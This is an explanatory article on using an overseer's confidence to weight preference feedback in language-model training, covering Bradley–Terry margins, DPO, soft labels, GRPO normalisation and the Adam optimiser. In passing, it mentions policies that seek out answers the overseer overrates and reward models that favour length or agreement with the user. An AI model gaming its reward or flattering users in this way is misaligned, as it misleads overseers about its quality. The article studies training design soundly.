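# Should an overseer's confidence decide how strongly a model is trained?

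## What is an overseer's confidence, and how does feedback change a model?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers shape its behaviour with feedback. The model writes answers, an overseer judges them, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those judged better. The overseer may be a person, a second model that scores each answer, a language model prompted to act as a judge, or some combination. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to any prompt.

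Overseers are surer of some verdicts than of others. Suppose a judge compares three pairs of answers and prefers answer A each time, but puts its chance of being right at 55% for the first pair, 75% for the second and 95% for the third. The usual training method treats the three verdicts equally. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on how laboratories collect comparisons, Lambert describes rating scales that record how much better one answer is. Early work on Claude, for example, used an eight-point scale that allowed no tie. But he reports that almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a preference of 0.51 and one of 0.99 then carry the same label.

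### From a verdict to an update

Most preference training rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden score $r$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Only the lead matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction (RLHF Book, an online textbook). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to predict who will win. Solving the formula for the lead converts the judge's three confidences into leads, or margins, of 0.20, 1.10 and 2.94.

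Nobody observes the scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. For each comparison, training lowers the loss $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the response that won and $r_l$ is the score of the one that lost. The derivative of the loss shows that each verdict pushes the margin $r_w - r_l$ up with strength $1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$. This is close to 1 when the reward model scores the losing response much higher and close to 0 when it scores the winning response much higher. The push doesn't depend on the overseer's confidence. A new reward model that scores all answers alike gets the same push of 0.5 from the 55% verdict as from the 95% verdict.

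The reward model then stands in for the overseer while the policy practises. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

This is the average reward of its responses $y$ to prompts $x$, minus a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model it started as. The KL divergence measures the drift, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

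In practice, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus a baseline. The advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less likely, and by how much. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) had their policy write eight solutions to each mathematics problem and used the mean reward of the eight as the baseline.

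The RLHF objective has a known solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Training all the way to it multiplies the policy's starting odds of giving A over B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. If the reward model had learned exactly the margins that match the judge's confidence, the multipliers would be these:

| Judge's confidence in A | Margin | Odds multiplier at β = 1 | Odds multiplier at β = 0.1 |
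|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3 | about 59,000 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 19 | about 6 trillion |

At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the model's odds of A over B by the judge's odds, so doubtful verdicts would already count for less without any special mechanism. But hard labels do not record which verdicts were doubtful, and the reward model can learn this only if similar pairs recur often enough for the verdicts to split. A small $\beta$ also exaggerates weak preferences. At $\beta = 0.1$, a verdict for A that is barely better than a coin toss makes A seven times as likely relative to B as it was before training.

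Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. They turned the solution around so that the reward becomes a function of the policy, $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is nearly impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

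$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each term of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is a response's implicit reward, $\hat r$. A DPO step raises the probability of the winner, lowers that of the loser, and scales both changes by $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. This factor measures how wrongly the policy currently ranks the pair, not how confident the overseer is. Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without it. At the first step the policy equals its reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and all three of the judge's verdicts again get a factor of 0.5.

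The overseer in these schemes can be a person, a model, or a person helped by models. In AI feedback, a language model following written instructions makes the comparisons that people would otherwise make. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In recursive oversight, already trained models help people judge the next model, which can then help them judge the one after it.

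### Where a confidence figure comes from

An overseer's confidence is the probability it gives to its verdict being right. People can report doubt directly if the form lets them. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of very short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and let them prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they were unable to compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as a 50/50 label and left out the pairs that contractors couldn't compare. A form that forces a choice between the two clips can't record either of these kinds of doubt.

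A developer can measure an AI judge's confidence by asking it to state a probability, or by reading the probability that the network assigned to the token "A" rather than "B" when it gave its verdict. The two figures can differ a good deal. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared them for OpenAI's GPT-5 judging pairs of chatbot answers. The stated probabilities differed from the judge's actual accuracy by 0.12 on average, and the token probabilities by 0.27.

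Token probabilities also have a weakness that comes from how judges write their answers. Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, and *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that the verdict token then only copies the decision reached in that reasoning. Its probability can therefore vary too little to distinguish close calls from clear ones. *VERDI* (2026) reports that when judges had to reply in a structured data format, between 99.4% and 100% of verdict-token probabilities exceeded 0.999.

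A reward model's confidence is its margin, the difference between its scores for two answers, which the Bradley–Terry model converts into a probability. The conversion works only for answers to the same prompt, because scores for different prompts have no common zero. AI judges that grade answers one at a time also produce margins, but coarse ones. Landesberg's judge used only about 20 distinct values on a scale of 0 to 100, and two thirds of its comparisons between similar answers were ties. The same judge could often tell tied answers apart when it compared them side by side, and its choices then matched the reference labels 78.5% of the time.

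Developers can also ask one judge repeatedly, or ask several judges, and use the share of votes as the confidence, so 11 votes out of 20 for A gives 55%. But the votes are not independent. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a study of AI judges that predict the results of A/B tests, measured correlations of 0.34 to 0.51 among votes on the same test, so 16 votes carried only about as much information as two independent ones (1.9 to 2.6). An even split is also ambiguous. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) note in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that it can come from judges who are each unsure or from confident judges who disagree with one another.

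The remaining common signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on different samples of the data. Christiano and colleagues used it to choose which clips to show people, and on some tasks this made performance worse. Disagreement has to be measured on margins, the differences between two answers' scores. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6. Their scores for each answer differ by five points, but both models put the first answer ahead by one point. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) makes this objection to ensembles that estimate uncertainty from single-answer scores.

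*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three of these signals on a model's own answers to 50 hard science questions. Correctness had a rank correlation of 0.31 with agreement among repeated answers, 0.21 with stated confidence, and 0.19 with the probability the model put on its answer being "True". All three correlations are weak, and the sample is too small to rank the signals.

### Three ways to be 55% sure

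The two answers in the pair on which the judge was 55% sure may be about equally good. For example, they could be thank-you notes that differ by a phrase, with A slightly warmer, so that a careful reader would pick A 55 times in 100. More thought would hardly help, and a wrong verdict would do almost no harm. In side-by-side comparisons, Landesberg's judge was less accurate on close pairs, getting 66.3% right when the quality gap was small and 94.1% when it was large.

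An overseer may also be unsure when one answer is much better, because they cannot tell which it is. Suppose two long proofs reach opposite conclusions and exactly one is sound. A judge who cannot follow either might lean slightly towards A, with 55% confidence. A workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, traces such verdicts to gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases. It holds these verdicts largely responsible for reward models that give too much weight to length or agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness. A wrong verdict on the proofs does serious damage. An expert could settle the question, which would move the 55% to nearly 0% or nearly 100%.

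People may also disagree about what counts as better. If 55 of 100 readers want the short answer and 45 want the long one, an overseer who knows this perfectly will still report 55%. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, and more than three quarters of the disagreements involved things like verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt. Reward models' scores largely failed to reflect this disagreement. One strong public model gave the chosen answer an average probability of 84% on pairs where annotators agreed, and still gave it 76% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

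But split votes do not always reflect different values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without a stable preference. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

The Bradley–Terry formula assigns a margin of 0.20 to all of these cases. That is about right for the thank-you notes. It is badly wrong for the proofs, where the true gap is large and only its direction is unknown. The divided readers have no single score that they all share. The formula gives the probability that people prefer one response, but not how much they prefer it. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) starts from this limitation.

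Statisticians call doubt epistemic if more information would remove it and aleatoric if it would not. The judge's doubt about the proofs is epistemic, while its doubt in cases of near-ties and divided readers is mostly aleatoric. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, shows that total uncertainty about the next label, measured as entropy, is exactly the sum of the two. Lail tested this split by having an AI judge read descriptions of 500 imaginary three-sided dice and estimate their biases, which were already known. As Lail updated the estimates with actual rolls, the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric part stayed around 0.86.

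A single confidence figure shows only the total of an overseer's doubt, but what a developer should do depends on where the doubt comes from. Doubt could be a reason to weaken the update, lower the answer's reward, or get a better judgement, and the better judgement is clearly worth getting only in the case of the proofs.

### When 55% is the right number

An overseer is calibrated if its confidence matches its record: among verdicts it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out the standard measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ verdicts into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between each confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome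 $y_i$, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. For example, suppose an overseer gives ten verdicts. It is 90% sure of six, and all six are right. It is 60% sure of the other four, and two are right. Accuracy and confidence differ by 0.1 in each group, so the ECE is 0.10. For the Brier score, the six verdicts at 90% contribute 0.01 each, the two right ones at 60% contribute 0.16 each, and the two wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The average is 1.10 / 10 = 0.11.

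If an overseer instead said 80% every time, its ECE would be exactly zero, because eight of the ten verdicts are right, and it would count as perfectly calibrated. But its confidence would be useless for deciding how strongly to train, because guesses and certain verdicts would get the same number. Its Brier score would be 0.16, which is worse than the first overseer's. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an overseer gets its best expected score only by reporting its true probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor accordingly report ECE but never use it to decide which reward is better. Another measure, AUROC, depends only on ranking. It is the chance that a right verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. The first overseer's AUROC is 0.875, while the constant one's is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

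Published calibration figures are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Agnihotri and Kapoor also say that none have been published for the AI judges that helped train DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3.

All these measures also need a standard for which verdicts were right, and for the divided readers someone has to choose one. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) built a predictor that reproduced the exact split among 100 annotators on each item of a language test. Scored against the majority answer, it was always correct but seldom fully confident, so its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps ECE but scores each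 prediction against the label of one annotator drawn at random. By that standard, a 55% forecast about the divided readers is right 55% of the time.

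## How can confidence make feedback push less?

Suppose a developer can trust an overseer's 55% confidence in a verdict. The developer can use that number in training in five ways: as the target the model learns to match, to scale the loss, to set a deduction from the reward, to decide whether to use the verdict at all, or to decide whether to get another judgement. Not all of these make a doubtful example push less, and some common training steps cancel the effect without any warning.

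### Five places to put the number

A soft label changes the target from a plain win for A to a probability $p$ that A wins. The loss for the comparison becomes

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

Here $d$ is the margin by which the model currently favours A, measured in scores for a reward model or in implicit rewards for DPO. With $p=1$ this is the usual loss. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes getting $p$ either by averaging several yes-or-no verdicts or by converting scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues also used soft labels when they recorded 50/50 labels for equally good clips.

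A confidence weight keeps the hard label but multiplies its loss by a number that depends on confidence. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) uses the weight $2p-1$, where $p$ is the confidence derived from the margin of a small reward model. Verdicts at 50%, 55%, 75% and 95% then get weights of 0, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. A weight of $p$ would reduce the loss much less, because a 50% verdict would keep half its strength. An overconfident reward model will still produce weights that are too high under $2p-1$. The formula guarantees only that the weight lies between 0 and 1, although Afzali and colleagues call it well calibrated.

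Pessimism lowers an answer's reward when the overseer is unsure about it. Suppose answers A and B both have an estimated reward of 2.0, with uncertainties of 0.2 for A and 1.5 for B. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves 1.8 for A and 0.5 for B. At $\beta=1$, training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of A over B by about 3.7. Without the subtraction, training would have left those odds unchanged, so pessimism creates a push away from the uncertain answer. Developers who use pessimism want this push because they worry that the policy will seek out answers that the overseer overrates.

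A cut-off replaces the sliding scale with a threshold. If the threshold is 80%, the developer discards a comparison on which the judge is 79% sure and trains at full strength on one at 81%. Afzali and colleagues also tried a relative cut-off, such as keeping only the most confident 30% of the small model's verdicts. When a judge grades answers one at a time, the developer can instead reject doubtful answers by giving a reward of 0 to any that the judge is less than 80% sure are correct. Discarding an example leaves the model unchanged, but a rejected answer gets the same reward as a wrong one, which makes rejection a crude form of pessimism.

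Routing uses confidence to decide who judges. The developer sends a doubtful case to a stronger model, a specialist or a panel, and trains on their verdict. If the judge favored one of the two long proofs with 55% confidence, but an expert favored the other with 98%, the feedback would push the model strongly in the opposite direction.

### Where the push ends

Soft labels and confidence weights look like two versions of the same idea, and on the first training step they are. The difference appears later. The push on the margin is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to $d$. For a soft label this is

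$$p\,(1-\sigma(d)) - (1-p)\,\sigma(d) = p-\sigma(d)$$

and for a hard label with weight $2p-1$ it is

$$(2p-1)\,(1-\sigma(d))$$

At $d=0$, where a new reward model or a DPO policy starts, both equal $p-\tfrac12$. But the soft label's push reaches zero when the model's own probability $\sigma(d)$ equals $p$, which happens at $d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Beyond that point it turns negative and pulls the margin back. The weighted label's push shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. For a verdict at 60%, the pushes are as follows:

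| Current margin for A | Model's probability for A | Hard label, full weight | Soft label, 0.6 | Hard label, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.02 |

So the soft label determines where learning ends, here at no more than 60% for A, while the weight mainly determines how fast the model learns. If the margin moves at a rate equal to the push, a full-weight label takes the model from indifference to 95% for A in about 21 units of training time. With a weight of 0.2, the model follows exactly the same path but takes about 105 units.

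The two methods differ because the loss for a soft label of $p$ is the sum of a hard-label loss for A, with weight $2p-1$, and a tie loss, with weight $2(1-p)$. At 60%, the hard label for A has a weight of 0.2, and the tie, which treats the answers as equally good, has a weight of 0.8. At $d=0$ the tie doesn't push in either direction, so the two methods start out the same. At $d=0.41$ it pushes back with a strength of 0.08, which exactly balances the push from the hard label.

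That tie suits the two thank-you notes, which are nearly equal, but it does harm with the proofs. Suppose B is the sound proof and other data has already taught the model to favour it with 95% probability. A verdict of 55% for A then pushes the model towards A with strength 0.50 as a soft label, but only 0.10 as a weighted label. If A is the sound proof and the model already favours it with 95% probability, the soft label pushes the model back towards 50% with strength 0.40, while the weighted label barely moves it. A soft label close to 50% is weak only when the model doesn't yet favour either answer. Otherwise it trains the model fairly strongly to treat the two answers as equal, and an overseer who can't tell which is better has no grounds for teaching that.

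*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* makes a similar objection to conservative DPO, the usual name for DPO with soft labels. It argues that at $p=0.5$ the method forces the policy to balance the two answers instead of leaving them alone. The paper proposes geometric DPO, which multiplies the margin $d$ inside the loss by $2p-1$ and so gives a push of $(2p-1)\,(1-\sigma((2p-1)d))$. This push is zero at $p=0.5$, whatever the margin. For any other verdict, it fades more slowly as the margin grows than the push from an ordinary weighted label. With a 60% verdict and a margin of 2, the push is still 0.08, compared with 0.02 for the weighted label.

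The same paper includes a toy experiment that supports pushing the model past the overseer's probability. The model chose among 100 actions, and the 500,000 training examples contained many actions from a low-reward region. Conservative DPO fitted the data accurately, so its most probable action lay in that region. Ordinary and geometric DPO moved probability to the high-reward actions. This shows that accurate preference probabilities don't guarantee good outputs. It is weaker evidence against soft labels, because the experiment computed every policy with $\beta$ fixed at 1. A smaller $\beta$ would also have moved the soft-label policy towards high rewards.

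A single weighted verdict keeps pushing the margin in one direction, but conflicting weighted verdicts bring it to a finite value. If a crowd compares ten near-identical pairs and splits six to four for A, hard labels of equal weight settle at a margin of 0.41, the same as a soft label of 60% for A. If instead one verdict for A has weight 0.1 and one for B has weight 0.9, the margin settles at −2.20, or 90% for B. Weights therefore affect what the model finally learns when examples conflict. However, an AI judge that always reports the likelier answer creates few such conflicts. If it is 60% confident in A, it will choose A all ten times, and the weighted labels will drive the margin up without limit.

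In DPO, if the margin grows without limit, the policy's probability for the losing answer falls towards zero relative to the winner. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports an argument from the developers of identity preference optimisation (IPO) that when preferences are nearly deterministic, DPO fits them at the expense of the KL penalty. IPO replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance between the margin, measured in log-probability ratios, and a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that this keeps the ratios near those of the reference model.

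In IPO, a confidence weight changes how fast the margin approaches its target but doesn't change the target. At $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5, and the margins for a 55% verdict and a 95% verdict both end there if nothing conflicts with those verdicts. The soft-label version of IPO changes the target to $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, which is 0.5 for the 55% verdict and 4.5 for the 95% one.

### Longer training wears a weight away

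If a weight mostly affects how fast a model learns, its effect should disappear with enough training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that it does. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and multiplied the loss on one class by factors from 1/256 to 256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After enough passes through the data, most of the weights no longer had this effect. The 17 differently weighted models agreed on 82% of test images on average, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. Fine-tuning the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases gave the same result.

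This happens because a large network can classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to sacrifice one example for another. Once it has done so, it can always lower the loss further by making its outputs more extreme. Earlier theory had shown that, in linear models, the boundary between the classes then approaches one that depends only on where the examples lie. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained this formally for deep networks. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading on the cat and dog images.

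Byrd and Lipton preserved some of the weights' effect by stopping training early or by penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation), but dropout, another common regulariser, did not help. They found it odd that the strength of an unrelated penalty should decide how much the weights matter. Likewise, a confidence weight of 0.2 does not fix how much the model will learn from an example, because that also depends on the number of epochs and the regularisation.

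This finding may not fully carry over to preference training. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes rather than single doubtful verdicts, and they trained on the images for 1,000 epochs, while Afzali and colleagues trained for only five. A weight should keep much of its effect over such a short run. Discarding an example is safer in this respect, because a discarded example has no effect however long training lasts.

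### Dividing by the group's spread

In reinforcement learning, graded rewards serve the same purpose as soft labels. If a judge gives one answer a 52% chance of being correct and another a 48% chance, the developer can use 0.52 and 0.48 as rewards. The small gap should lead to a small update, but this depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into advantages.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero reasoning model, samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes

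$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Rewards of 0.52 and 0.48 have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Rewards of 1 and 0 have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.50, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. The judge's near-guess therefore trains the model as strongly as a certain verdict. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in every group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the rewards. Even a reward model that has learned from soft labels to put one pair 0.20 apart and another 2.94 apart will produce the same advantages for both.

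In larger groups, the division preserves the relative sizes of the differences between rewards but removes their overall scale. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.54 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1, three of −0.58 and one of +1.73. A prompt on which the judge can hardly tell the answers apart therefore counts as much as one on which it finds large differences. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) adds that in groups of more than two, the division also shifts the policy at which training settles, by an amount that doesn't steadily grow or shrink with group size.

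This matters more because small gaps in reward are often mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus random error. When the answers are about equally good, most of the spread in their rewards is error, and the division enlarges it to the size of a real difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in each prompt's update. For a given level of reward noise, the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards, so a prompt with a hundredth of the variance has a bound a hundred times as high.

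*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend films, books and music, using requests on Reddit and the titles that people suggested in reply. One natural reward for a title is the average of the votes, which is the share of responders who named it. But suppose that only one of the model's lists contains a hit, on a title that one responder in 40 suggested. After the division, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had suggested the title. In one run with averaged rewards, a Llama model diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps.

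Averaging a judge's runs before computing advantages can remove the effect of its confidence. Suppose a judge prefers A to B in 55% of repeated runs. If the developer runs it once per update and gives the preferred answer a reward of 1 and the other 0, A's advantage is +1 in 55% of updates and −1 in the rest. The average is 0.10, which equals the confidence weight $2p-1$. If the developer first averages many runs into rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, A's advantage is +1 every time, even though these rewards estimate the judge's confidence better than a single run does. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* includes a version that computes the advantages separately for each responder before averaging them. This improved recall, the share of suggested titles that the model's list included, by 0.93 percentage points over sampling one responder at a time.

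But dividing by the group's spread is not always harmful. In the same study, a Qwen model trained well on averaged rewards divided this way once the researchers controlled the length of its lists, and it did slightly better than with averaged rewards scaled over the whole batch. Amplifying a single vote is a worst case, and how often it happens depends on the task.

### Keeping the reward's own scale

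The simplest remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed this in a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". The advantage is then $r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)$. Rewards of 0.52 and 0.48 give +0.02 and −0.02, while rewards of 1 and 0 give +0.50 and −0.50, so the fully confident verdict pushes 25 times as hard. The variant also drops GRPO's division by the length of each answer, which had made the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers than for short ones.

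Liu and colleagues objected to the division because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy, not because they doubted the judge. Their rewards came from an exact answer checker. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that when one of eight answers is right, the update is 66% as large as for an even split under GRPO, but only 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. The spread of these rewards measures how often the policy succeeds, not how confident the checker is, because a checker that gives only 0 or 1 doesn't express confidence.

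When every answer in a group is wrong, an exact checker scores them all 0, so the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when every answer is right, and Bay and Yearick calculate that the two cases together make up 44% of groups of eight on a large mathematics dataset. If an AI judge instead graded the wrong answers at 0.02 and 0.03, GRPO would train on those differences at full strength. GRPO implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, but one typical value, 0.0001, is far too small to prevent this. Dr. GRPO would make only a very small update from the same grades.

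Experiments fit this account. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a learned reward model, with and without the division. Leaving out the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, from 57.0% to 61.2%. It made little difference on mathematics with exact 0-or-1 rewards. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a judge's calibrated probability that an answer is correct as the reward. They used the Dr. GRPO loss so that the probability "enters the gradient on its own scale".

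A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which Liu and colleagues describe as the usual practice in reinforcement learning. If a batch has two prompts, one with rewards of 0.52 and 0.48 and the other with 1 and 0, the advantages become about ±0.06 and ±1.41, the same 25-to-1 ratio as before scaling. Batch scaling therefore preserves differences in confidence between prompts. But if the judge became less sure about everything at once, batch scaling would enlarge all the advantages and hide the change.

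Dropping the division by the standard deviation doesn't help when the answer with the doubtful score is an outlier in its group. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give an example with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good short answer scores 8. A wordy one, of a kind that the reward model judges unreliably, scores 20 and raises the group's mean to 9. GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66. Subtracting the mean is enough to make the good answer's advantage negative, though Pan and colleagues blame standardisation as a whole. Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide, would give −1 and +11, in the same proportion.

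Their remedy puts a confidence weight on each answer's advantage. They estimate the variance of the reward model's error for answer $i$, $\sigma_i^2$, and the variance $s^2$ of the true differences in quality within the group, and multiply the advantage by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma_i^2}$$

An answer whose error variance is four times the true variance keeps one fifth of its advantage. Pan and colleagues also divide by $s$ instead of the full standard deviation. If all the answers in a group are equally noisy, the resulting advantages equal GRPO's usual advantages times the square root of the share of variance that is real. A group whose variance is three-quarters noise would then push half as hard as under GRPO, so the method restores some of the difference between prompts that GRPO removes. Whether it produces better models is still open, because Pan and colleagues tested only how well their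 uncertainty estimates pick out accurate rewards and left the reinforcement learning to future work.

### What the optimiser cancels

A throttle that survives the calculation of advantages still has to pass through the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the model's parameters. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps a running average $\hat m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of its square, and moves the parameter by

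$$-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Multiplying every gradient by $c$ multiplies $\hat m$ by $c$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by $c$ as well, so the two cancel. A developer who gives every verdict a weight of 0.2 because the overseer is generally unreliable will get almost exactly the same model as one who uses no weights.

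Adam preserves the relative weights of verdicts within a batch. If two verdicts have weights 0.1 and 0.9, the second contributes nine times as much to the combined gradient, and Adam rescales the total afterwards. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) explains that Adam "rescales the mixture without changing its composition". In the paper's test with forecasting models, three data sources entered the loss at different scales and still converged at different rates under Adam.

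Adam scales each step using $\hat v$, a running average of the squared gradient that covers roughly the last thousand steps at the default settings. One doubtful batch among many confident ones therefore still causes a smaller step. But if the overseer becomes less sure over thousands of steps, perhaps because the policy has started to write answers that are harder to judge, $\hat v$ shrinks too and the steps gradually return to full size, just when a developer would most want them to stay small. Adam also normalises each parameter separately. If some parameters get their gradients almost entirely from doubtful examples, for instance because those examples are all in one specialised field, Adam will enlarge the updates to those parameters as well.

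Some training code cancels a common factor even before the optimiser acts, by dividing the weighted loss by the sum of the weights in the batch:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

When the loss is divided by the sum of the weights, verdicts with weights of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 get 7%, 33% and 60% of the total weight, which preserves their order. But a batch in which every weight is 0.1 trains the model exactly as strongly as one in which every weight is 1, and in a batch of one the weight has no effect. Dividing by the number of examples instead preserves the difference between such batches, at least until Adam's running average of squared gradients adjusts to the smaller gradients.

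### Scaling rewards and changing β

To make generally doubtful feedback push less, a developer needs a term in the objective that competes with the reward. In RLHF, that term is the KL penalty. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, and halving every reward has the same effect on the optimum as doubling $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the judge's 75% verdict multiplied the odds of A over B by about 59,000. Either change reduces that factor to 243. Adam doesn't undo this, because it rescales the reward and penalty gradients together, which keeps their ratio the same.

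The same reasoning applies to each prompt separately. Multiplying the rewards for one prompt by a confidence $c$ gives that prompt its own KL coefficient, $\beta/c$, which keeps the final policy closer to its starting point on that prompt. If the developer instead multiplies the prompt's whole objective by $c$, including the KL penalty, the best policy for that prompt stays the same and the model only approaches it more slowly. A confidence weight on the DPO loss has this second effect, because DPO builds the penalty into the loss.

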